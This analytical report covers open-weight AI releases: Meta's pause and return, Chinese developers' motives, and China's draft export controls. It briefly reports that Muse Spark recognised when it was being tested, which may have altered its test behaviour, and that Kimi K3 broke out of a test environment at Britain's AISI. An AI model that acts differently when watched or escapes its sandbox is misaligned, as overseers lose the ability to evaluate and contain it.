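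That 92% could still mean a large difference in ability, because even a poor assistant can score high on this scale. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with plain LLaMA-13B, which barely follows instructions, LLaMA scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or about 74% of Vicuna's score. ChatGPT's answers were still better than Vicuna's on most of the questions. The developers called the test "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at grading code and mathematics, which were among Vicuna's weaknesses.

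Both tests support the more modest claim that in about a month, small university teams with a few hundred dollars each had turned LLaMA into assistants that were pleasant to talk to. How much of ChatGPT's underlying ability such imitation transfers is a separate question, which later researchers tested more carefully.

### Did the weights cause the jump?

Open models took off after Meta's weights got out, but other developments that helped had come earlier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 in November 2022, which gave everyone a strong model to copy. The "self-instruct" method that Stanford adapted appeared in December. LoRA, which dated from 2021, made fine-tuning take fewer computing resources by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged.

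Alpaca is a poor example of what better weights could do. Its base model, LLaMA-7B, scored 35.1 on MMLU, only slightly above the 33.6 scored by GPT-NeoX-20B, which anyone could already download. LLaMA-7B was much smaller, and so cheaper to tune and run. But fine-tuning GPT-NeoX-20B on the same 52,000 examples would probably have brought much of the same improvement in following instructions. The software company Databricks tried something close to this in March 2023, when it trained the nearly two-year-old GPT-J on Alpaca's examples. The resulting model, Dolly, could follow simple instructions.

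Post-training could also raise an existing model's test scores. The 30-billion-parameter OPT went from 26.1 to 43.2 on MMLU after Meta fine-tuned it on instructions, a gain of 17 points. But LLaMA-33B, about the same size, scored 57.8 without such fine-tuning. On this comparison, better pretraining added nearly 32 points, almost twice the gain OPT got from post-training.

Some gains didn't require a strong teacher. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on instructions using a published Google method, and its score rose from 63.4 to 68.9. LoRA wasn't essential either, since the Stanford team didn't use it. It mattered more to people like Wang, who wanted to do the same on cheaper hardware.

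ChatGPT's outputs and the new fine-tuning methods probably made open models behave like assistants, while LLaMA raised how much those assistants could know and do. Without LLaMA, open models would still have learned to act as assistants in 2023, but with roughly the knowledge of GPT-J or OPT until somebody published a better base model.

This is only one case, and it unfolded within about four months, so the split can't be exact. ChatGPT's popularity also brought in many people who had never tried to build a language model, and nobody can say how much they would have achieved with the older weights.

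### What would be different in a halt today

If major releases stopped now, trailing actors would still have much better models than they had in 2020. The largest openly available model of GPT-3's general kind was then about the size of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Today people already have models with more than a trillion parameters that can follow instructions and write software.

After a halt, outsiders would also still have the know-how they lacked in 2020. Much of the 32-month delay came from copying a wasteful design and not knowing how to turn a base model into an assistant. Developers have since published solutions to both problems. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists three more in the ten months after LLaMA (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral), two of them from Mistral, a company founded in 2023. Many more teams would know how to train a good model than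 in 2020, even if they had stopped publishing.

Outsiders waited a long time for API access because OpenAI was cautious with a new kind of product, but the wait ended during this period. Several companies now sell access to strong closed models, though they could tighten their rules again.

Pretraining, by contrast, now takes much more compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text. By that rule, EleutherAI used about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-NeoX-20B, and Meta used about 5.5 × 10²³ for LLaMA-65B. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro is about 18 times Meta's figure and 170 times EleutherAI's. In 2022, volunteers with 96 borrowed GPUs could publish the largest open model of its kind. With the same hardware and efficiency, a training run of V4-Pro's size would take them about 170 times as long.

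## What happened when Meta stopped releasing its best models?

Until Meta released LLaMA, outsiders could download only weak models. Two years later, Meta came close to testing what happens when strong open releases stop. It released no major open language model for 16 months after April 2025, and for the last four of those months it kept a much better model closed.

The best open model kept improving without Meta, and developers moved to Chinese models, though most of them moved before Meta withheld any of its own. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a company that has fallen behind stops releasing open models than of what happens when the leader stops.

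### The case for openness, and Llama 4

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open-weight models such as Llama, which he called "open source", in a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He compared AI to Unix, an operating system whose proprietary versions lost out to the free Linux. If nobody else used Llama, he wrote, no community would grow around it, and Meta would do "no better than the closed variants of Unix" (quoted in Bender, 2026, *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*).

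He also thought Meta could afford to give its models away because, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it didn't depend on selling access to them. Releasing Llama did not "undercut our revenue", according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* reports that he had expected Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" from 2025. But he said on a podcast that year that a large enough change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish.

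The Unix argument only works if other people want to use Llama, and they had little reason to use Llama 4, which was released in April 2025. Critics widely dismissed it as "a dud", according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta also later admitted that it had published benchmark results from versions of the model that it had tuned for particular tasks and never released. The version people could download did worse.

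Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, averages its results into a score called the Intelligence Index. The two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released four months after them, scored 33 in a later ranking reported by The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*.

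### From "unchanged" to closed

Meta responded by reorganising. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and made Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

In July, the New York Times reported that Wang and a few of the unit's other leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, and developing a closed one instead. A Meta spokesperson replied that "our position on open source AI is unchanged" and said the company would keep releasing leading open models and would train "a mix of open and closed models", as it always had. The technology writer Siegler quoted both the report and the reply in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, and didn't believe the reply.

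On 30 July, Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at everything. He wrote that Meta should share the benefits as widely as possible, but he expected new safety problems, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta announced its quarterly results the same day and, according to ZDNet Korea's *[SW키트] 개방형 AI 전략 바꾸는 메타...'라마' 경쟁력 흔들리나*, promised heavy investment in superintelligence and indicated that it would struggle to keep its open policy as it was.

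Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as Meta's first new release since Llama 4 and its first without open weights. Anyone could use it in Meta's app, but outside developers could build on it only if Meta picked them for a private API trial. Kahn pointed out that this made it even harder to access than the closed models Meta's rivals sold. Wang said Meta had "plans to open-source future versions", and Zuckerberg also promised new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

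The 16 months therefore fall into two periods. Until April 2026, Meta had little to withhold, as far as outsiders can tell. It may have held back Behemoth, but it spent nine of those months rebuilding its pretraining methods. After April, it had a strong new model that it could have released for download but didn't.

### Why did Meta close its models?

Zuckerberg cited safety as the reason, but that is a poor explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta said the model lacked the autonomy to carry out the cyberattack and loss-of-control scenarios it was worried about. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* also found that the model complied with cyber-misuse requests less often than any comparable model. The low compliance rate would have mattered less in an open release, since people with the weights can train a model to stop refusing, but the lack of autonomy would mostly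 have carried over.

There was some reason to doubt these tests, because Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark was more likely than any other model it had seen to recognise when it was being tested. Meta found early signs that this affected the model's behaviour on a small number of tests, but decided it was no reason to delay the launch. Six months later, in October, Meta published the weights of a stronger version. It is therefore hard to believe that the April model's weights were too dangerous to release, though Zuckerberg may have been sincerely worried about future systems.

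Meta had financial reasons to stop releasing its best models. In 2024 it could give Llama away without losing sales because it wasn't selling access to models. By July 2026 it was selling Muse Spark 1.1, which at launch was available only through Meta's own API, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*. Publishing the weights would have let other hosts undercut Meta's price. Meta had also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure, and The Decoder suggested in April that this spending had to start paying for itself. Meta had apparently asked partners earlier to help pay for Llama, but Siegler says none agreed because they could have the model for free.

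Another explanation is that rivals were benefiting from Meta's work. Siegler suspected that DeepSeek had distilled Llama into models better than Llama. He offered no evidence, and the Times said only that Meta's open-source code had helped DeepSeek. In 2024 Zuckerberg had wanted other companies to build on Llama, so if their use of it began to bother him, it was probably because some of them had overtaken Meta.

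The failure of Llama 4 probably determined when Meta stopped releasing its best models. It led Meta to bring in new leaders, who were discussing a closed model within weeks. But the failure can't explain the decision by itself, because a company loses little by giving away a weak model. Meta closed its models once it had one that people might pay for, which again suggests that money mattered most.

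### The return to open models

Meta began publishing weights again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to Reuters, it is a small model that can run on a computer with a single graphics card. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark. Siegler noted that Glimmer was well short of Meta's best. When it released Glimmer, Meta also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its strongest model.

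Meta released that version, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It handles both text and images and can take in a million tokens at once.

Meta advertised that two Apple Mac Studio computers could run the model. Each can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so a pair holds about 1,020. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model would need more than 1,600 gigabytes, so it must be compressed to roughly one byte per parameter or less to fit. Two such computers are expensive for an individual, but a small company could use them to run the model without renting data-centre chips.

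The licence lets many developers use the model for free. They may train their own versions or distil smaller models from it, according to Financial Express's *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Its main restriction is the $20 million revenue threshold for companies that sell access to the model, which protects Meta's API business from large hosts.

Meta claimed that Muse Spark Open rivalled the leading Chinese open models and beat them in some cases, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. After Llama 4, people have good reason to wait for independent tests before believing this. As a rough guide, the closed Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index in August, three points below Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). The open version had additional safety training, so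 its score could differ somewhat.

Meta's return to open releases was also only partial. On 12 October, three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta had announced two new closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. It had also updated the closed Muse Spark to version 1.3 in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Outsiders waited 71 days after the release of Muse Spark 1.2 for its weights, and by then Meta's best models were newer ones they couldn't download.

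Siegler predicted in July 2025 that Meta would adopt roughly this policy, keeping its most advanced models closed and publishing some older and smaller ones. The policy also matches the "mix of open and closed models" in the spokesperson's statement, although Meta had gone more than a year without publishing a leading open model.

### Why did Meta come back?

Zuckerberg explained the return in an essay in August. A year earlier he had cited safety as a reason to be careful with open releases, but now he argued that powerful AI in the hands of a few companies was the greater danger. In September he said he was much more worried about "a small number of labs or people having control", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

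He also presented American open models as the right response to Chinese ones. He opposed restricting access to foreign models and asked Washington to remove obstacles, including some involving training data, that he said put American developers at a disadvantage. To answer safety concerns, he promised that Meta's independent board would approve the release criteria and check whether each model met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

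Other explanations are more commercial. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* points to customers, who faced much higher bills to run AI and wanted more control over their models. Nolan thinks Meta also wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Meta's competitive position makes this plausible. Its closed Muse Spark 1.2 was only tied for third among American developers, and it was awkward to sell because its scores were close to those of Chinese models that anyone could download. There was much less competition among top American open models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept their best models closed.

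The commercial explanations fit Meta's behaviour better than Zuckerberg's own explanation does. If he mainly feared a concentration of power, he had more reason to publish Wonder than any other model, but he kept it closed. He could argue that people have wide access to Wonder through Meta without open weights, but OpenAI could make the same argument about ChatGPT.

### Where Llama's users went

Developers had largely moved on from Llama by the time Meta kept Muse Spark closed. In Lambert and Brand's data, Alibaba has had a large share of new derivatives since at least May 2025, two months before Zuckerberg's "careful" letter and almost a year before Muse Spark. Llama had dropped out of the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter by August 2025.

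Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in almost the same week as Zuckerberg's letter. These totals include every download since late 2023, so Chinese models must already have been gaining for some time.

Meta's decision to close its models can't have caused most of the shift. Developers left because Llama 4 was weak and better models were available. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 all came out in the first seven months of 2025. Many Chinese models also had more permissive licences than Llama, as somebody in the Korean software industry told ZDNet Korea that August. Others in the industry already predicted that China would take over the open market. They also feared serious damage to the open-source community worldwide, because so many companies and laboratories had built on Llama.

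The first prediction came true within months, but there is little sign of serious damage. Developers who had adapted a Llama model could keep using it, and those starting something new had a better model to build on. Some must have spent time and money switching, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

### Did the best open model keep improving?

It did, and quickly. The table compares the Intelligence Index scores of the best open model, the best closed model and Meta's newest model at three points during the gap. The scores in the first row, except Llama's, come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

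| Date | Best open model | Best closed model | Meta's newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | GLM-4.7: 42 | GPT-5.2: 51 | Llama 4 Maverick (open): 18 |
| June 2026 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | Claude Opus 4.8: 61 | Muse Spark (closed): 52 |
| August 2026 | Kimi K3: 57 | Claude Opus 5: 61 | Muse Spark 1.2 (closed): 54 |

Between the start of the year and June, the best open model gained 12 points and the best closed model gained 10. The August scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, since Artificial Analysis had by then lowered the first Muse Spark's score from 52 to 43, presumably because it had changed its tests. But in August Kimi K3 was still only four points behind the best closed model.

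Epoch AI's results are a little less encouraging, since the average lag it measured grew by a month. Meta's absence probably didn't cause this, because Llama 4 was so far behind that a modest successor would not have raised the best open score.

### What outsiders lost when Muse Spark stayed closed

If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights at launch, Muse Spark would have become the best open model, with a score of 52, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. But Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 54, before the end of April. On this index, Meta's decision therefore delayed the arrival of an open model scoring at least 52 by about three weeks at most.

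Later versions would have added even less. Muse Spark 1.1 tied with the open GLM-5.2 in July, both scoring 51, and Muse Spark 1.2 trailed Kimi K3 in August.

An average of many tests can hide losses in particular fields. Muse Spark was relatively weak at coding and long tasks, where the Chinese models were strong. It did best at understanding images and in medicine. In Meta's own tests it scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, slightly above GPT-5.4 and well above the other leading closed models. A hospital that wanted to run a model on its own machines may have been set back by more than three weeks, though independent testers would need to confirm Meta's figure.

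This calculation also leaves out anything other developers would have learned from Muse Spark's weights. They could have studied how Meta built it or trained their own models on its outputs without paying for them. The scores don't measure how much that would have helped them.

The loss was small mainly because Chinese developers were already ahead. In the summer of 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that the top open models were mostly Chinese, according to Today Headline's *Meta changes course on open-source AI as China pushes ahead*. No company had to start releasing models, or release better ones, to make up for Meta's absence. We therefore can't infer from Meta's absence whether others would step in if the leading releasers left, and a wider halt could also stop releases from the companies that replaced Meta.

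For people who would use only American models, Meta's absence did leave a gap among the best models, which other American companies partly filled. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, which scored 33, and Google released Gemma 4 31B in April 2026, which scored 39. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra reached 48 by June. All three were far better than Llama 4, so this group's options kept improving too.

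They would still have gained much more from an open Muse Spark, which was 13 points ahead of Gemma 4 in April and four points ahead of Nemotron in June. Unless another American company matched it sooner, these users waited 190 days after Muse Spark's April launch for a model as good, Muse Spark Open.

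## Would Chinese developers keep the supply going?

Outsiders lost little when Meta stopped publishing its best models, because Chinese companies were already publishing better ones. Those companies might stop too, either because they would earn more from closed models or because the Chinese government tells them to. Alibaba kept its newest flagship closed in November 2026, and since October the government has been preparing an export licence that would cover the strongest Chinese models. But the supply has continued so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December, about three weeks after the government announced its plan.

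### Why Chinese companies give their models away

The best-supported motive for releasing open weights is to reach users abroad. Chinese developers came to the market after OpenAI and Google, and foreign customers had little reason to send them data. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) argues that they earned trust by publishing their weights and designs, which brought them users and a brand, though they gave up revenue. Alibaba, for example, would probably have found it much harder to persuade Airbnb to use its models through an API.

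Developers can later turn some of this reach into income. Z.ai sells access to its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Moonshot and Z.ai have agreed to share revenue with large American cloud companies, according to Xataka's *Entre expandir sus modelos de IA por todo el mundo o protegerlos*. The condition for large hosts in Kimi K3's licence serves the same purpose.

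Chinese developers also lack computing power, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. A company that sells API access must run every request on chips it owns or rents, while people who download a model supply their own. A company with little hardware can therefore reach more users by publishing its model than it could serve itself. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, trained its open Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei chips while the United States was tightening those restrictions, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The shortage's effect on release decisions is less clear, since Alibaba faces it too and still keeps some of its best models closed.

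DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to them. He also thought that closed models give only brief protection when technology changes quickly. Founders tend to describe their own motives favorably, but DeepSeek has kept publishing its main models since then.

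Open weights also put pressure on American prices. Once a model is public, any host can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Xataka describes this as a Chinese strategy to weaken American rivals. The effect on prices is easier to show than the intention, because falling prices also hurt a company that makes its money by selling access to its own models. The strategy makes more sense for a government, or for a company that earns its money elsewhere.

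Xiaomi, which sells phones and cars, and Meituan, which delivers food, are companies of that kind. Both have trained models with roughly a trillion parameters or more, and they lose few sales by publishing them.

The government encourages all this in public. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) praised it as the world's largest open model and a new step for Chinese AI. 科技日报 is the official newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which co-signed the draft export controls three months later. Praise doesn't commit officials to anything, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if they came to see open models as dangerous.

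### Which motives would survive commercial success?

The reach a company gains by releasing open weights matters most when it is little known. Once it has customers, it has more business to lose to other companies that host and sell the same model. Alibaba is the best test of this because its Qwen models are the most downloaded in the world. It still publishes smaller models but has withheld several of its strongest.

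In spring 2026, Stanford researcher Graham Webster attributed one of these closures, Alibaba's, to company strategy in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. He reasoned that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their top models afterwards, which would have been unlikely if the government had ordered Alibaba to stop.

Chinese developers would have less reason to release model weights for others to run if they had more chips. Alibaba designs its own chips and aims to build 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. A company with that much hardware would rather have customers run its models on its own machines than on another company's.

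DeepSeek may soon face the same choice. It reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Investors who put in that much will presumably want it to earn more from its models. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, already have public shareholders.

Commercial success would weaken recruitment and official approval less than other reasons for releasing open models, but neither requires a company to publish its best model. Engineers can build a reputation on papers and smaller releases, and officials can praise those as well. Xiaomi and Meituan could keep giving away their best models for longer than the others, though Meta was in their position in 2024 and stopped giving away its best models once it had something to sell.

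A successful Chinese developer will therefore probably do what Alibaba does now, publishing mid-sized models and selling access to its best ones. Most people who build on Qwen would hardly notice, since they mainly use small models. The best available open model would be weaker only if Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all did the same.

### What they published and withheld in 2026

| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
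|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| April | DeepSeek | V4-Pro | Open |
| June | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Open |
| July | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open |
| August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Open |
| August | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Open |
| November | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| November | China Telecom | Xing4.1-Preview | Open |

Alibaba's closure of Qwen3.6-Plus in spring looked like the possible start of a general retreat from open weights, but no such retreat followed that summer. In late July, *美国大辩论，“撕裂”硅谷！* (岳 and 兰, 2026) listed Kimi K3, the finished version of DeepSeek V4 and a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen as big Chinese releases expected soon. Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July, according to 虎嗅网's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), which also reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to beat Claude Fable 5 and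 GPT-5.6 on a leading coding ranking. Moonshot was therefore giving away a model it could have sold at a good price.

Alibaba followed in August with Qwen3.8-2.4T, the first model in its top "Max" tier with public weights. But it did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, which launched on 16 November and also has 2.4 trillion parameters. Customers can only pay to use it, at $1.50 per million input tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba said the model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, and it promised smaller versions soon.

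Stan writes that earlier Qwen flagships had public weights, unlike Qwen4-Max, and Webster wrote that the spring closure was the first time Alibaba had closed a top model. Both overstate how open Alibaba had been, since Qwen3-Max, from 2025, was also closed. Alibaba's August decision was unusual, and the November launch mostly returned the company to its old policy.

An open release can also leave out some of a model's capabilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of their latest models before launch. Z.ai instead reviewed GLM-5.3's security risks and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights.

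The companies had reasons of their own to be careful. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment at Britain's AISI, though it didn't try to attack anyone else's website. If this caution spreads, the open models available to trailing actors could keep getting better in general but improve much more slowly at hacking, and perhaps later at biology.

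### The meetings before the draft

In the summer, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to their best models. Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks, two of whom said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear whether they would take effect.

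Webster suggested two signs to watch for after the report. Companies that used to publish their best model might close it, or open models might arrive with government-required limits. Something like each has since happened. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, and open models arrived with weaker hacking abilities. But Alibaba had closed models before the report, and the hacking incidents gave companies a reason to act without an order, so both events are weaker evidence of government pressure than they would otherwise be.

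玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, later confirmed part of the story. Its article *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* says officials began work on new export rules in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry groups and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told the account that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries to match industry developments, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The article aimed to reassure readers, but it is plausible on this point because the draft contains several exceptions that help AI companies.

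### What companies must do now

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued the rules on 16 October 2026 as Announcement 48. It proposes additions to a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. China has had the catalogue since 2001. Recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries, according to ChinaTalk.

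The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

Only one part is already in force. Since 16 October, anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register the export with the Ministry of Commerce. The duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, and it also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete on that date. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the events that trigger it:

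- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- letting someone abroad use technology that is in China;
- a foreign entity gaining ownership or control of the technology;
- anything else that the ministry later specifies.

An open-weight release seems to fall under the second trigger. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example, and an open licence gives foreigners permission to use them. ChinaTalk also noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which could well describe posting a model online.

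Registration is a notice to the government. Jincheng Tongda & Neal distinguish it from an export licence and say it is meant to let officials track exports and prevent risks. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is in the catalogue. ChinaTalk, writing when the rules were still a draft, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration.

According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week of the announcement and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about this. If the claim is true, the registration system did not delay them for long. Investors took the news well. On 23 October, MiniMax's shares rose by almost 17% and Z.ai's by more than 8%, according to 世界新聞網's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. The share prices don't show whether investors cared about open releases or only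 about sales abroad.

### Which models would need a licence?

The draft licence covers the core technology of large models, which includes their weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, design, and methods for training and running them efficiently. A model comes under this entry if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
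- it ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

The Straits Times said the size and ranking conditions apply to models trained on "important data", the official term for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public. The law firms put such data in a separate entry, and they are more likely to be right because they went through the list entry by entry. On their reading, a model needs a licence if it meets any one of the three conditions, whatever data it was trained on.

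The compute condition affects nobody yet. According to Epoch AI's estimates, as reported by ChinaTalk, no published Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP as of 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro had used about a tenth.

Chinese models can grow very large without reaching this limit because many are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and training compute depends on the parameters in use. Judging by its full name, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters at a time. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

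The size condition is much easier to meet. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters in October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. Qwen4-Max has since joined them, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

ChinaTalk points out that a company could avoid the size condition by staying just under 2 trillion parameters. Its model might lose little capability as a result, since Amazon's Ergo is well under that size and came fairly close to Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding.

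The ranking condition is harder to avoid. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms, and covers overall performance, specialised skills, global usage, safety, training efficiency and "others". The draft does not name a specific ranking. A top-ten place on any one of these measures might be enough, so nearly any model strong enough to become the best open model would probably qualify.

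The table shows how the conditions would apply to a new export of each model. The draft exempts models whose weights are already public, so for those the table is only an illustration.

| Model | Parameters | Condition it would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion | Size |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | Ranking, almost certainly |
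| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking, if any |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | Ranking, because of its heavy use |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | Ranking, if any |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Probably none |

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is cheap and far from the strongest model, but OpenRouter's customers use it heavily. If the ministry counts OpenRouter as a large industry platform, the model's popularity alone would make it subject to control.

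It is also unclear how a company should rank a model that no outsider has tested. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 days before publishing the weights, which gave testers time to score the model. A company that announced a model and published its weights on the same day could argue that the model had no ranking yet.

### How could companies still publish?

The draft distinguishes several ways of taking a model abroad. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's Q&A explaining them. The table applies to models that meet one of the three conditions.

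| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence needed |
| Supplies a light version that runs on a customer's device | No licence needed |
| Shares technology that is already public | No licence needed |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer or cloud company | Ordinary licence |

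IT之家's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) shows that the announcement itself exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, academic papers or similar means. Existing open models therefore stay available, and companies can go on supporting them. The exemption doesn't cover a new model's first release, because the model is not yet public at that point.

The automatic licence would fill this gap. The ministry says it would apply when companies open-source AI technology, and that companies could export the technology more or less as soon as they report the export. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* paraphrased the ministry in English as saying that such exports could "proceed upon registration". If the final rules match this description, publishing a model like Kimi K3 would require some paperwork and little waiting.

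The draft even favours openness in one respect. If Alibaba wanted an American cloud company to run Qwen4-Max in that company's data centres, it would be sending unpublished weights abroad and would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse. It could get an automatic licence if it published the same weights. Xataka reports that Moonshot's and Z.ai's arrangements with American cloud companies might conflict with the draft, but the arrangements should likewise be safer for models the two developers have already published.

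The automatic licence applies only to entries that require a licence, and the draft has no such route for banned technologies. One ban covers models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category. Another covers AI that creates and alters malicious code, if it meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A general-purpose model with strong hacking skills might come close to this description, which gives companies another reason to remove those skills before release.

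Models trained on important data need a licence whatever their size. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. The first applies if such data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets several safety conditions. The second applies if the data were lawfully available to the public. Developers that train mainly on public web pages may rarely need a licence, but China Telecom and other state-owned companies with sensitive records might.

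### Has the licence requirement taken effect?

The proposed changes don't seem to have taken effect by early December 2026. The public could comment until 15 November, and no announcement of a final catalogue has surfaced. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, but it refers to the consultation in the present tense, so the firm may have written it several weeks earlier.

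For now, a company that wants to publish a strong model has to register but doesn't need the new licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the promised exceptions yet, since the final text and its procedures could differ.

This interval gives companies a reason to hurry because, as ChinaTalk notes, anything they publish before the final rules take effect will already be public and therefore exempt. Some of the autumn's releases may have come early for this reason. If so, the autumn's pace overstates the underlying supply, and releases could slow for a while after the final catalogue appears, even if the ministry approves every application.

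### Does the draft lead to closure?

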